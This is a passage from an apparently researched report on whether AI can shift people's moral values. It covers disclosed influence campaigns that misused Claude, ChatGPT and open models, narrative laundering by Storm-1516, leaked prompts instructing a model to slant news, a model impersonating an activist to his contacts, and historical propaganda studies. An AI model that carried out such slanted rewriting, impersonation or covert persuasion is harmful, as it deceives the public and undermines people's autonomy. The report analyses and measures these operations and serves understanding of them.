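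The death penalty is more clearly a moral question than most of the topics in the feed experiments, so this result comes closer to showing a change in values. But the team asked people about the same issue they had just written about. The result doesn't show whether someone who turned against the death penalty also became more merciful towards criminals in general, or still opposed it a month later.

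There is less evidence about chatbots that have a slant but no instruction to persuade. In one experiment in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025), participants chose character traits for men and women after seeing short descriptions from GPT-3.5. Descriptions that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and descriptions that challenged the stereotypes made them less so. The same design can therefore work in either direction, but the experiment measured choices that people made with the AI's help, and they may have gone back to their old habits without it.

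Lyu and colleagues' work with chatbots programmed to have a moral outlook is still the best evidence that a slanted product can affect people's general moral inclinations.

### Who controls what people see

Hidden instructions were enough to slant a model in 2023, so anyone who downloads an open-weights model can do the same. They would still have to find users, whereas a company could add a slanted assistant to an email service that many people already use.

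Social media platforms also start with a large audience. In late 2020, Facebook had 231 million American users a month. If a change to its ranking shifted the opinion of one user in a hundred, that would be 2.3 million people. By contrast, Piccardi and colleagues had to recruit participants, persuade them to install an extension and pay them $20 each for ten days. At that rate, paying a million participants would cost $20 million. The extension worked only on desktop computers. Because the researchers didn't have access to all of X's posts, they could add only hostile posts that had already appeared in another participant's feed.

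A platform's owner can also try a new ranking on some of its users and see within hours what they click on, share and ignore. It may already know a good deal about those users. For the 2020 experiments, Meta used an internal system that estimated the political leaning of every adult American user. A person who downloads a model gets no audience with it, and no information about who reads its output or how they respond.

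However, in the experiment on hostile posts, the researchers found no clear difference in likes, reposts or time spent on X, even though feelings towards the other party changed. A company that tracked only those measures would have missed the effect. It could instead put survey questions in the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did, and train its ranking system on the answers. It would then have much of the evidence that the historical record lacks. The lack of any clear change in engagement also suggests that a company could tilt a feed in this way without losing much business.

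A feed can have a political slant even if nobody intended one. Gauthier and colleagues note that an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Their own experiment doesn't show why the algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023, but they stress that such effects depend on the owner's preferences, which can change when the platform is sold.

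Outsiders would struggle to detect a deliberate change. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics says in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that platforms' algorithms have little external oversight, and that real-world experiments on them generally need cooperation that companies rarely give. Browser extensions let researchers experiment without that cooperation, but only on people who agree to install them.

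Someone without a platform can still use a downloaded model to write large numbers of posts, or plant stories in the hope that chatbots will repeat them. But other companies' systems will determine how many people see this material.

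## How influence campaigns use AI and what they achieve

An influence campaign is an organised effort to shape public opinion or debate, often with its sponsor hidden. Governments, political groups and commercial firms run them, and many now use AI to write posts, study audiences and manage their own staff. AI has made this work cheaper. There is much less evidence that it has made campaigns better at changing minds, and nobody has shown that any campaign changed a population's moral values.

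### What AI does in a campaign

People running an influence campaign have to follow what the public is saying, decide whom to address, produce material, get it seen and find out whether it worked. AI companies have caught users trying to do all of this with their models. The fullest account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers nine influence campaigns and several surveillance operations that the company cut off from its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

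Monitoring opinion suits language models well because it mostly means summarising large amounts of text. Users whom Anthropic links to a Chinese city's cyber police used Claude to help run a system that produced daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. China already had a large opinion-monitoring industry. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) traces it to the Communist Party's fear of public anger and to a 2016 directive that made every level of government responsible for responding quickly when it breaks out. Courts, hospitals and universities now routinely pay firms to watch what people say about them online.

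A platform that Anthropic links to S2T, a commercial intelligence firm, profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf by sorting them into six groups, including clerical, military, young and rural. Its briefings scored the mood of each Gulf nationality and recommended messages to counter unwelcome opinions. Anthropic banned the account behind it while the platform was still a pilot.

An Istanbul company combined census data with millions of voter records and used them to exploit tensions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 of Malaysia's constituencies. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, analysed about 52,000 archived messages to write psychological dossiers on dozens of individuals inside Iran.

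Producing material is the most familiar use of AI and the one with the most obvious savings. A single operator in Bangladesh wrote a program that requested false news from Claude in fixed batches, producing at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories that favoured a party that had lost power. A French advertising agency had Claude rewrite the same news report in opposite political directions for different audiences. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help manage staff, first having it draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and then having it recommend which writers to dismiss.

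In 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* predicted that cheaper propaganda would lead more people to produce it. Anthropic's cases fit that prediction, since they include lone operators and marketing firms as well as governments.

Spreading the material is harder. The Istanbul company's platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X and let customers choose how many artificial views a politician's posts would get. Someone requested a million for Malaysia's prime minister. But views by fake accounts don't persuade anyone, except perhaps by making the politician look popular. According to Michigan Public (2024), Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI could write more and translate better, but a campaign still needed a credible way to get its content in front of people. Two years later, Anthropic similarly found that most of the content it traced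 drew little or no response from real people, and that the campaigns with the widest real audiences were those that state media broadcast.

Campaigns seem to be worst at measuring their results. The Malaysian platform's dashboards counted likes and views from its own fake accounts. Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had not caused, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

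In ProgressGym's framework, the system sends a message, then questions the person again and learns from the answer. A campaign that counts only views and likes doesn't collect such answers, so if it used AI to improve its methods, the AI would learn how to collect views and likes. None of the campaigns described here is known to have compared the opinions of people who saw its messages with those of similar people who didn't.

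### GoLaxy's profiles

GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is the closest known case of an organisation modelling people to influence them. In August 2025, the *New York Times* reported on internal company documents that researchers at Vanderbilt University had found and archived. The documents reportedly described a system for following public debate, profiling individuals, including their values and beliefs, and writing messages tailored to each. The company had gathered material on 117 members of the US Congress, more than a fifth of the total, and on over 2,000 other American public figures.

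GoLaxy denied that it was building a network of fake accounts or psychological profiles. The documents are good evidence of what the company was working on but weaker evidence of what it could do, because a firm that sells propaganda tools to a government has good reason to make them sound powerful, even in internal papers that may later become sales material.

Independent checks suggest that the work had not got far. Ohlberg reports that the fake accounts researchers identified from the files were in early development and did not yet appear to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was experimenting with systems that would comment, repost and like posts automatically, but across the industry such systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. Most products help human commentators, for example by assigning them tasks and recording what they post.

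Even an accurate profile describes only a person's present values, not how a message would change them. If GoLaxy knew a senator cared a great deal about loyalty to allies, it still wouldn't know whether a story about an ungrateful ally would change her vote or make her defend the ally more strongly. Nothing in Ohlberg's account suggests that the company had tested this. Personal information also added very little to a chatbot's effect in the laboratory. Richer profiles might do better, but there is no evidence that GoLaxy's did.

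The company's experience at home may not help it much abroad either. Chinese firms developed their methods in a country where the authorities can delete opposing views as well as flood a discussion with favourable ones, but they generally can't delete anything on Western platforms. Ohlberg warns that products designed around domestic priorities may be less effective elsewhere.

A more immediate benefit of AI for these firms is probably fluency in foreign languages. Ohlberg notes that China's influence industry has too few skilled people who know foreign languages well, and that language models can partly make up for the shortage. A company that once wrote only clumsy English can now post fluently in twenty languages, even if it doesn't understand its audience's values.

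### How far the disclosed campaigns spread

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table shows some of their ratings.

| Campaign | What it made or did | Where it spread | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, pro-government posts | Batches of 50 posts written to look spontaneous | Did not reach real people | One |
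| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible response | Two |
| Malaysia, election platform | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No spread to real communities found | Two |
| Bangladesh, false news | At least 300 invented stories | Matching videos on several platforms | Three |
| Central African Republic, pro-Russian content | Daily scripts and news items | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |
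| Latin America, Russian front organisation | Forged documents, a school hoax and a fake research centre | News reports and a politician's response | Five |

The French agency's results show that volume achieves little by itself. The agency published in about 20 languages, ran a matching X account for each site and used more than 250 other accounts to post comments, yet most of the articles Anthropic identified drew hardly any response. Chinese accounts that posted about American data centres and tariffs had no more success. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer critical of the United States. OpenAI found that most posts from one group of these accounts received little or no visible engagement.

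Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the Category Five campaign was the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level. By their own account, the operators sent emails in May 2026 that appeared to come from a regional education authority in Peru. They tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, and a Polish outlet picked up the story. A far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

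AI contributed little to these events. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT mostly for internal reports, but also to forge leaks and write scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators' supposed research centre published work by real people in Latin America who apparently did not know that Russians were employing them. The hoax worked because teachers trusted an official-looking email and Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera.

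The rating also shows a limitation of the scale, which records how far a story travelled and who responded to it, but not how many people believed it or whether it changed what they thought. One politician's reaction was enough to put the Peruvian hoax above a radio station that broadcasts pro-Russian material to Central Africans every day, though the station may well have influenced more people.

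The two highest-rated campaigns may also share an operator. Anthropic linked the radio operation to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's influence work, and OpenAI found signs that Politology was behind the Latin American campaign. If both companies are right, the campaigns that spread furthest were run by people with years of experience and access to established outlets. Far less successful operators can also use both companies' models, so experience and access probably explain more of the difference in reach than AI does.

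Placing articles in real publications also worked better than posting from fake accounts. Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles by seven invented journalists and pitch them to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, though only some of them would have seen any given article. The same operators' social media comments attracted few likes, views or replies. AI does seem to have made a real difference in placing the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies such campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would print.

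Claiming ties to real experts doesn't guarantee an audience, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the institute listed at least three of the Council's current or former experts as affiliates, and none of them had heard of it. The campaign's reach was still modest, at the low end of Category Three. A separate Russian operation, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025), got about 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos, or roughly 5,000 each, and OpenAI saw no sign that the videos had caught on more widely.

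These disclosures are not a fair sample of all campaigns, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases. That probably makes AI's role look more advanced than it usually is. The company also banned several campaigns before they could build an audience, which partly explains their low reach. It can't directly follow a campaign once the content leaves its service, so it relies on public reporting and other companies' data to judge what happened next.

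### Campaigns that use open models

AI companies can ban people from using the models they host, but they can't stop someone from running a downloaded model on their own computer. Some campaigns already appear to use downloaded models. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,646 French articles from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that publishes material for the pro-Russian campaign Storm-1516.

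On 50 of the sites, the researchers found 238 articles, about 9% of the total, with leftover text that evidently came from a language model and that the operators hadn't removed. Of these, 81 contained a claim to be an expert of some kind, 42 switched into English, and the other 115 contained comments on the task the model had been given.

One of these comments listed ten instructions for rewriting an article about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with notes on how the model had followed each. The instructions included writing in French, removing references to other media, condemning President Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and speaking positively about Vladimir Putin. Another article on the sites blamed Macron's government for ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles and so worsening a critical economic situation.

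Slips like these prove that the operators used a language model but don't identify it. To identify it, Icard and colleagues had seven models rewrite the articles, since language models tend to change AI-written text less than human-written text. The results supported an earlier finding by Insikt Group, a team of security researchers, that the campaign used models from the Llama 3 family. They also suggested that it used models from the French company Mistral. This evidence is indirect, because different models can write in similar ways.

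The operators of the French websites wanted a model that could rewrite news with a slant, and an ordinary one did that well enough. They did not need anything like ProgressGym's historical models, which are also versions of Llama 3.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a second case, involving a user apparently linked to Chinese law enforcement whose operation ran the Chinese open-weights models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. OpenAI learned about this from the person's use of ChatGPT. If the operation had used only its local models, OpenAI would have had no record of it, so there are probably more such campaigns than is publicly known. Ohlberg also reports that Chinese companies, including GoLaxy, have built DeepSeek's models into their products.

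Small models can do much of the writing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) showed that models running on ordinary hardware could keep up coherent political personas without human help. The design of the persona affected their behaviour more than the choice of model did. When the models had to answer counter-arguments, they held to their assigned ideology more firmly and produced more extreme content. Olejnik concludes that defenders should focus more on detecting campaigns than on restricting access to models, because such consistent personas are easier to recognise. The experiment did not test whether the content persuaded anyone.

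### Invented stories about Zelensky

Researchers have also measured unusually clearly what Storm-1516, a covert campaign, achieved. A team at Clemson University identified it in late 2023, and Microsoft later named it. Its main technique, as the Clemson team explained in Lawfare, is narrative laundering, which passes an invented story through intermediaries until it becomes part of genuine conversation. The campaign first puts the story online. Influencers working for the campaign then repeat it to communities likely to want to believe it, and ordinary people pass it on without knowing where it came from.

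The Storm-1516 campaign has become more important to Russia's propaganda. *400 and Counting* (Maitland and Lee, 2025) analysed a database of false claims about the war in Ukraine kept by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. It found that in 2025, covert Russian operations overtook official state media as the largest source of such claims, and that Storm-1516 was prominent among those operations.

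Linvill, Patrick Warren and their colleagues measured how far 11 of its stories spread on X and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. All the stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife of extravagant purchases, such as a villa in Egypt, a Bugatti sports car and a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Linvill and Warren described the work in an interview for Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026).

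The researchers used unusual keywords to measure how far these false stories spread. Almost nobody had mentioned Zelensky and Cartier together before the campaign did, and it is hard to discuss the jewellery story without naming Cartier. The researchers compared the proportion of X posts about Zelensky that contained a story's keyword before and after the story appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8% of the posts about him in the week after its launch.

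This striking result is hard to attribute to ordinary news because the starting point was near zero. But a keyword count also includes posts that mock or debunk the story and posts by the campaign's own influencers. The researchers chose stories that were already well documented, which may have left out many that failed. The figure also covers only one week on one platform, where people especially interested in politics may write a large share of the posts.

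It also doesn't measure what AI contributed. The essential steps were inventing a memorable lie and getting influencers to repeat it, and people could do both long before language models existed. AI can make supporting material, such as the articles on CopyCop's websites, cheaper to produce.

Planted stories can now also reach people through chatbots, which may repeat what they find online. Someone who distrusts an anonymous website may believe the same claim from a chatbot. In 2024, NewsGuard asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from a network of Russian fake news sites, and they repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the current rate may be very different.

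### Did anyone change their mind?

Getting people to talk about a story doesn't necessarily change what they believe, and studies that looked for changes in belief have mostly found none. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign*, Eady and colleagues (2023) examined Russia's best-known campaign, which targeted the 2016 US presidential election. They surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the election year and identified which posts from Russian accounts could have appeared in those users' feeds.

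About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian posts, and strong Republicans saw the most. Everyone saw far more posts from ordinary news media and politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between seeing the Russian posts and later changes in political attitudes, polarisation or voting. Bail and colleagues (2020) also found no substantial effect on six measures of attitudes and behaviour among Twitter users who had interacted with such Russian accounts in late 2017.

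These findings fit the rest of the evidence well. People who see a campaign's posts often agree with it already, and the posts are a small part of what they see in their feeds. But neither study was a randomised experiment, and neither could rule out small effects. Both also looked at accounts run by people, before language models could write fluent posts or hold conversations.

The older results are least reassuring about conversation. In experiments, talking with a chatbot shifted opinions more than reading a message did, but almost every campaign described here still relied on posts, articles, videos and broadcasts. The MEK-linked operation was an exception. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. This avoided the problem of getting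 people to listen. Nobody outside the operation knows whether it changed the contacts' views. It reached few people compared with a broadcaster, and impersonating someone to his friends is hard to do on a large scale without getting caught.

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The evidence supports that view. A company can count the articles a campaign produced, and researchers can trace where they spread, but detecting persuasion requires measuring people's opinions. Proof is therefore lacking partly because of a lack of measurement. Still, the studies that did measure opinions found little effect.

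Linvill argues that persuasion may be the wrong test for Storm-1516, which he thinks is trying to change what people talk about. This can be as powerful as changing their minds, he says, because politicians may take the conversation as a sign of what the public believes. A legislator who sees post after post about Zelensky's jewellery might conclude that voters are tired of paying for the war, even if no voter has changed their mind. The argument is plausible, and the Polish politician's reaction to the Peruvian hoax shows that a planted story can draw a public response from someone in office. But the 8% figure measures only the conversation, not whether it led politicians to misjudge public opinion or changed how any of them voted.

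A change of topic could also affect moral judgements without affecting values. Someone may believe both that invaded countries deserve help and that corrupt leaders do not. The first belief will probably guide their opinion on aid to Ukraine if the news is about bombed cities, and the second might if it is about Cartier jewellery. Their opinion would then change while both beliefs stayed the same. It might change back as soon as the news did, so this is a poor way to produce lasting moral change, though it could be enough to win a vote in parliament.

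Most of these campaigns were not trying to change moral values. The instructions that leaked onto the French websites named leaders to condemn or praise, and the French advertising agency supported different sides for different audiences. An Iranian campaign in Anthropic's report came closer, because its material included attacks on the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority. If these attacks made readers more willing to accept the persecution, that would be a terrible moral change. Anthropic found the campaign's material on channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and those channels' followers may have needed little persuading. No known survey compared their views on how Bahá'ís should be treated before and after they saw the material.

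## What schools, broadcasters and television series did to values

Governments and broadcasters have sometimes repeated a message for years, and researchers have later measured the effects. In the cases below, the messages changed attitudes and behavior, and one change was still visible half a century later. But most of the effects were modest, and some messages failed or backfired. Nobody involved used a predictive model of moral change.

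Researchers can't randomly assign people to a dictatorship's schools or a television network, so they look for natural experiments. In these, an accident of timing or geography exposes some people to a message but not other, similar people.

### New textbooks in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new high school curriculum that the government openly designed to shape students' beliefs. The new Politics textbooks put more emphasis on the rule of law, China's one-party form of democracy, the faults of free markets, unity between ethnic groups and protecting the environment. The word "election" appeared twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones.

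Provinces switched in different years, each time starting with the students who were entering high school. Two students a year apart in the same province could therefore have entirely different textbooks. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, used these differences to analyse a survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University, some of whom had left school almost four years earlier. Their statistical model is

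$$y_{icp}=\gamma_c+\delta_p+\beta\,\text{New}_{cp}+\varepsilon_{icp}.$$

Here $y_{icp}$ is the answer of student $i$, from year group $c$ and province $p$. $\gamma_c$ covers anything that affected a whole year group across China, $\delta_p$ covers lasting differences between provinces, and $\varepsilon_{icp}$ covers everything else. $\text{New}_{cp}$ is 1 if the student had the new books and 0 if not, so $\beta$ is the effect of the books. For example, if trust in officials rises by 0.4 points from one year group to the next in a province that switched, and by 0.1 in a province that didn't, the estimated effect of the textbooks is 0.3 points.

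Students who had used the new textbooks trusted officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. These attitudes shifted by about 10–20% of a standard deviation, roughly as much as opinions shifted after seven weeks of X's algorithmic feed. The textbook effects, however, came from three years of lessons and persisted after students had left school.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who came to hold a view among those who would otherwise have rejected it. The median rate across all the questions was 8%. At that rate, if 40% of students would have held a view anyway, 44.8% hold it after lessons with the new books, because 8% of the remaining 60% have changed their minds.

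The students probably weren't just giving safe answers, because they answered privately online and 65% rated their trust in local government at or below the midpoint of the scale. Their trust in banks, foreign investors and other non-government bodies did not change, so the books hadn't just made them more trusting in general.

The curriculum did not achieve the two goals closest to values. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not clearly change, and their concern for the environment fell slightly if it changed at all. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students may have seen environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted.

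The effects on behaviour were mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have invested in stocks and bonds, which fits their doubts about markets, but they were not clearly more politically active. The researchers estimated from a separate survey that the extra trust in officials could make people 15–20% less likely to join a protest or refuse to pay taxes. This estimate assumes that trust causes people to obey, which the survey can't show.

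### Nazi schooling

The Nazi regime tried to teach children racial hatred in almost every school subject and made them join the Hitler Youth, where the lessons continued. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006. Respondents counted as committed antisemites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

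About 10% of Germans born in the 1930s met this definition, more than twice the share among those born in the 1920s or 1940s. After adjusting for education and other characteristics, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that people born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed antisemites than everyone else, whose rate was 3.6%. The gap fell to 3.9 points when they compared only people born before 1950.

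This generation also gave more hostile answers to a wider set of questions, including whether Jews should have equal rights and how they would feel about having a Jewish neighbour or relative. This breadth suggests that their values changed, not just a single opinion.

But everyone born in the 1930s also grew up with war and defeat, and a comparison between generations can't fully separate those experiences from schooling. People born in the 1920s also had Nazi schooling and were more hostile to Jews on average, but the men were not more likely to be committed antisemites, which is a further difficulty. Voigtländer and Voth argue that many of the most fanatical young men died in the war, and found that fewer men of that age had survived in places with more antisemitic activity.

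Differences between towns give stronger evidence. Decades before the Nazis came to power, parties with an exclusively anti-Jewish programme ran in German elections. The researchers estimate that being born in the 1930s made someone about 4 percentage points more likely to be a committed antisemite in a town where those parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where they had won 10%. War and defeat alone wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

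The effect was no larger on children who grew up in towns with more radios, cinema seats or Nazi party members. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations probably mattered more than broadcasts or films. Because schools and youth organisations were both universal, the researchers couldn't test either directly or tell their effects apart.

### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) found that once the Nazi regime was established, its radio broadcasts incited antisemitic acts and led ordinary citizens to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts were most effective where antisemitism had historically been high, and they backfired where it had been low.

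Schooling had a weaker effect in less antisemitic towns, but it doesn't seem to have backfired there. This may be because young children had few settled beliefs with which to resist what they heard, whereas many radio listeners were adults.

The best-known case of radio propaganda is RTLM, a Rwandan station that called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority during the 1994 genocide, in which at least 500,000 Tutsis died. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused. Rwanda's many hills blocked the signal in some villages but not in others nearby. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages within the same district and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter, so the remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a hill was in the way. He measured participation in the violence by the number of people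 later prosecuted in each village.

A one-standard-deviation increase in coverage by the radio station that called for genocide raised participation in the genocide by 12–13%. Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 participants, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station. Coverage by a station that did not call for genocide had no such effect, which suggests that the content mattered, not just radio reception.

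Much of the effect spread from person to person. The broadcasts drew an estimated 6,000 people into militias in villages that could receive them, and another 16,000 in neighbouring villages. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

Many accounts of the genocide give the station a much larger role. Straus argues in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that its effect was real but marginal, because the violence began early in some places that the signal probably didn't reach. An estimate of 10% fits this view. Yanagizawa-Drott's comparison of nearby villages is better suited to isolating the radio's effect than Straus's regional maps are.

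Danning, a later critic, doubts even the 10%. In FIRE's *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, he points out that Rwandans often gathered to listen wherever reception was good, so coverage is a poor measure of how many people heard the station. He also found that removing coverage from the statistical model barely changed how well it predicted violence. I think this second result is weak evidence, because a factor responsible for a tenth of participation may add little to a prediction when other causes matter far more. The first objection is more serious, but if villages with poor coverage heard the broadcasts anyway, comparing villages by coverage would tend to understate the broadcasts' effect.

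The study measured conduct, not values. RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish killers, and threatened Hutus who refused to take part. Some people may have joined in out of fear or to steal property, without coming to believe that killing their neighbours was right.

### Soap operas in Brazil

Brazilian soap operas, called novelas, changed family life without anyone planning it. The average number of children per woman in Brazil fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000, although the government had no population control policy. During those years the Globo network, which made nearly all the country's novelas, spread area by area. In 115 of its novelas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had only one.

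*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) compared areas of Brazil before and after Globo's television signal arrived. Its main result, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), is that the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average. This drop is about as large as the effect of 1.6 more years of education, and accounts for about 7% of the overall fall in fertility.

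The working paper *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) gives several reasons to doubt that the network expanded first into areas where families were already shrinking. Governments awarded broadcasting licences largely as political favours. Births fell only after the signal arrived, and coverage in neighbouring areas had no effect.

Other results suggest that the novelas themselves, and not just television, affected births. A rival network that relied on imported programmes had no clear effect on births. Globo's effect was stronger for women close in age to that year's main characters. Parents also seem to have copied names from the screen. In metropolitan areas with Globo's signal, there was a 33% chance that the 20 most popular baby names included a main character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% in areas without it.

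The census data don't cover attitudes, so the study can't show whether women came to value large families less. They may have already wanted fewer children and learned from the novelas that this was acceptable.

The military regime didn't choose the direction of the change either, even though it had backed Globo to build a national identity. It was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. Some of the writers opposed the regime and used their plots to promote new values, including women's independence.

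### What the efforts had in common

The table compares the four main cases on the conditions that might explain their effects.

| Effort | Control of the channel | Who responded | Length | Role of existing beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | State set the lessons and exams | High school students | 3 years | No clear difference by family background |
| Nazi schooling | Compulsory schools and youth groups | Children and teenagers | Up to 12 years | Stronger where antisemitism was already common |
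| RTLM in Rwanda | Most popular station; few people read newspapers | Militias and civilians | About 1 year | Not measured directly |
| Brazilian novelas | One network made nearly all of them | Mainly women aged 25–44 | Years or decades | Not measured |

Control of a channel that reached a large audience is the only condition that clearly recurs. Partial control could be enough. Chinese students could find other views online, and those who used foreign media responded to the textbooks about as much as everyone else, but students still had to study the books for their exams. China has since tightened its control over what pupils read. According to The China Story's *The Changing ‘Dream’ in the Classroom*, a national commission has overseen school textbooks since 2017, and there are plans to replace regional versions with standard ones.

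The evidence that young people are easier to influence is fairly weak. The two school cases involved young people, but the Chinese study had no older comparison group. In Brazil, the novelas had no clear effect on births among women aged 15–24. The proportional effect was largest among women aged 35–44, many of whom were deciding whether to stop having children.

Most of the cases involved long exposure, but none of the studies tested whether more years of exposure produced a larger effect. RTLM, however, had been on air for less than a year when the genocide began. Its broadcasts changed conduct, but nobody knows whether they changed values for long.

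In Germany, the effects of both schooling and radio depended heavily on whether the message agreed with people's existing beliefs. Agreement may matter less when the subject is unfamiliar. In China, having parents in the Communist Party made no clear difference to how students responded, and Peking University's students have a reputation for being liberal and critical of the government.

### What a downloaded model would add

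A downloaded model can write a textbook chapter or a soap opera script, but its user would still have to find an audience, as the covert online campaigns did. A model could be more useful to a government or broadcaster, which already has an audience. Even then, cheaper material might not add much, since the Nazi regime and RTLM had plenty of propaganda without it.

Better forecasts could help more. If Chinese officials had been able to predict that their environmental lessons would fail, they could have saved years. But the simulated respondents described earlier were not reliable enough to make such predictions. Planners may learn more from simpler evidence about where a message will find support. In Germany, election results from before 1914 predicted where Nazi teaching would later work best.

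A state could also put a slanted chatbot in every classroom. Pupils would have to attend the lessons, and the chatbot, unlike a textbook, could reply to each pupil's objections. The chatbot experiments were far too short to show what years of such lessons would do.

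## Where persuasion becomes manipulation in ethics, law and company rules

Abolitionists tried to change what people thought was right, and campaigns against drink-driving do the same. A rule against every deliberate attempt to change morals would forbid both. A usable safeguard has to target wrongful methods or harmful results, and philosophers, EU lawmakers and AI companies define these differently.

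### Four tests for wrongful influence

Most accounts of manipulation use one or more of four tests. Influence is suspect if it:

- bypasses a person's reasoning
- hides its source or its aim
- exploits a weakness
- leaves the person unable to revise the result later.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. A loan advert that appears only when someone's messages suggest they are desperate for money would fit this definition. The borrower may end up poorer, but Susser and colleagues see a deeper harm to autonomy, a person's control over their own decisions.

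In their reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock dispute this last step. They argue that a person can fall for manipulation and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who thinks a technology reduces autonomy needs to test whether it does. If they are right, finding a hidden technique in a chatbot doesn't prove that it makes users less autonomous. A safeguard could still forbid the technique because it is dishonest.

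Each test flags some influence that seems acceptable. Abolitionists circulated a diagram of a slave ship packed with people to shock viewers, but it also showed what the ships were like, so the shock gave people a reason to object. If Appiah is right that honour and shame drove abolition, allowing only calm argument would have ruled out much of what worked. Hiding a source can also be justified, as when a dissident publishes anonymously to avoid prison.

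A warning can satisfy the test about hidden aims without reducing the influence. In the autocomplete experiments described earlier, warning people that the writing assistant was biased did not reduce its effect on their opinions.

The test of whether people can revise the result matters most for value lock-in. The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of posts, that the legitimacy of a change in values depends on how it came about. One person suspects they are missing something in jazz, keeps going to concerts and gradually comes to love it. Another joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make them love jazz. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first chose the process and could have stopped at any point.

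Ammann also describes someone whose new passion for jazz comes from a recommender system. That person never set out to change, and the system served the company's interests, but nobody coerced them. Ammann considers this neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Much of the influence in the feed experiments is similar. Ammann leaves parenting and education for later work, though these are where people most often shape the values of someone who can't yet choose.

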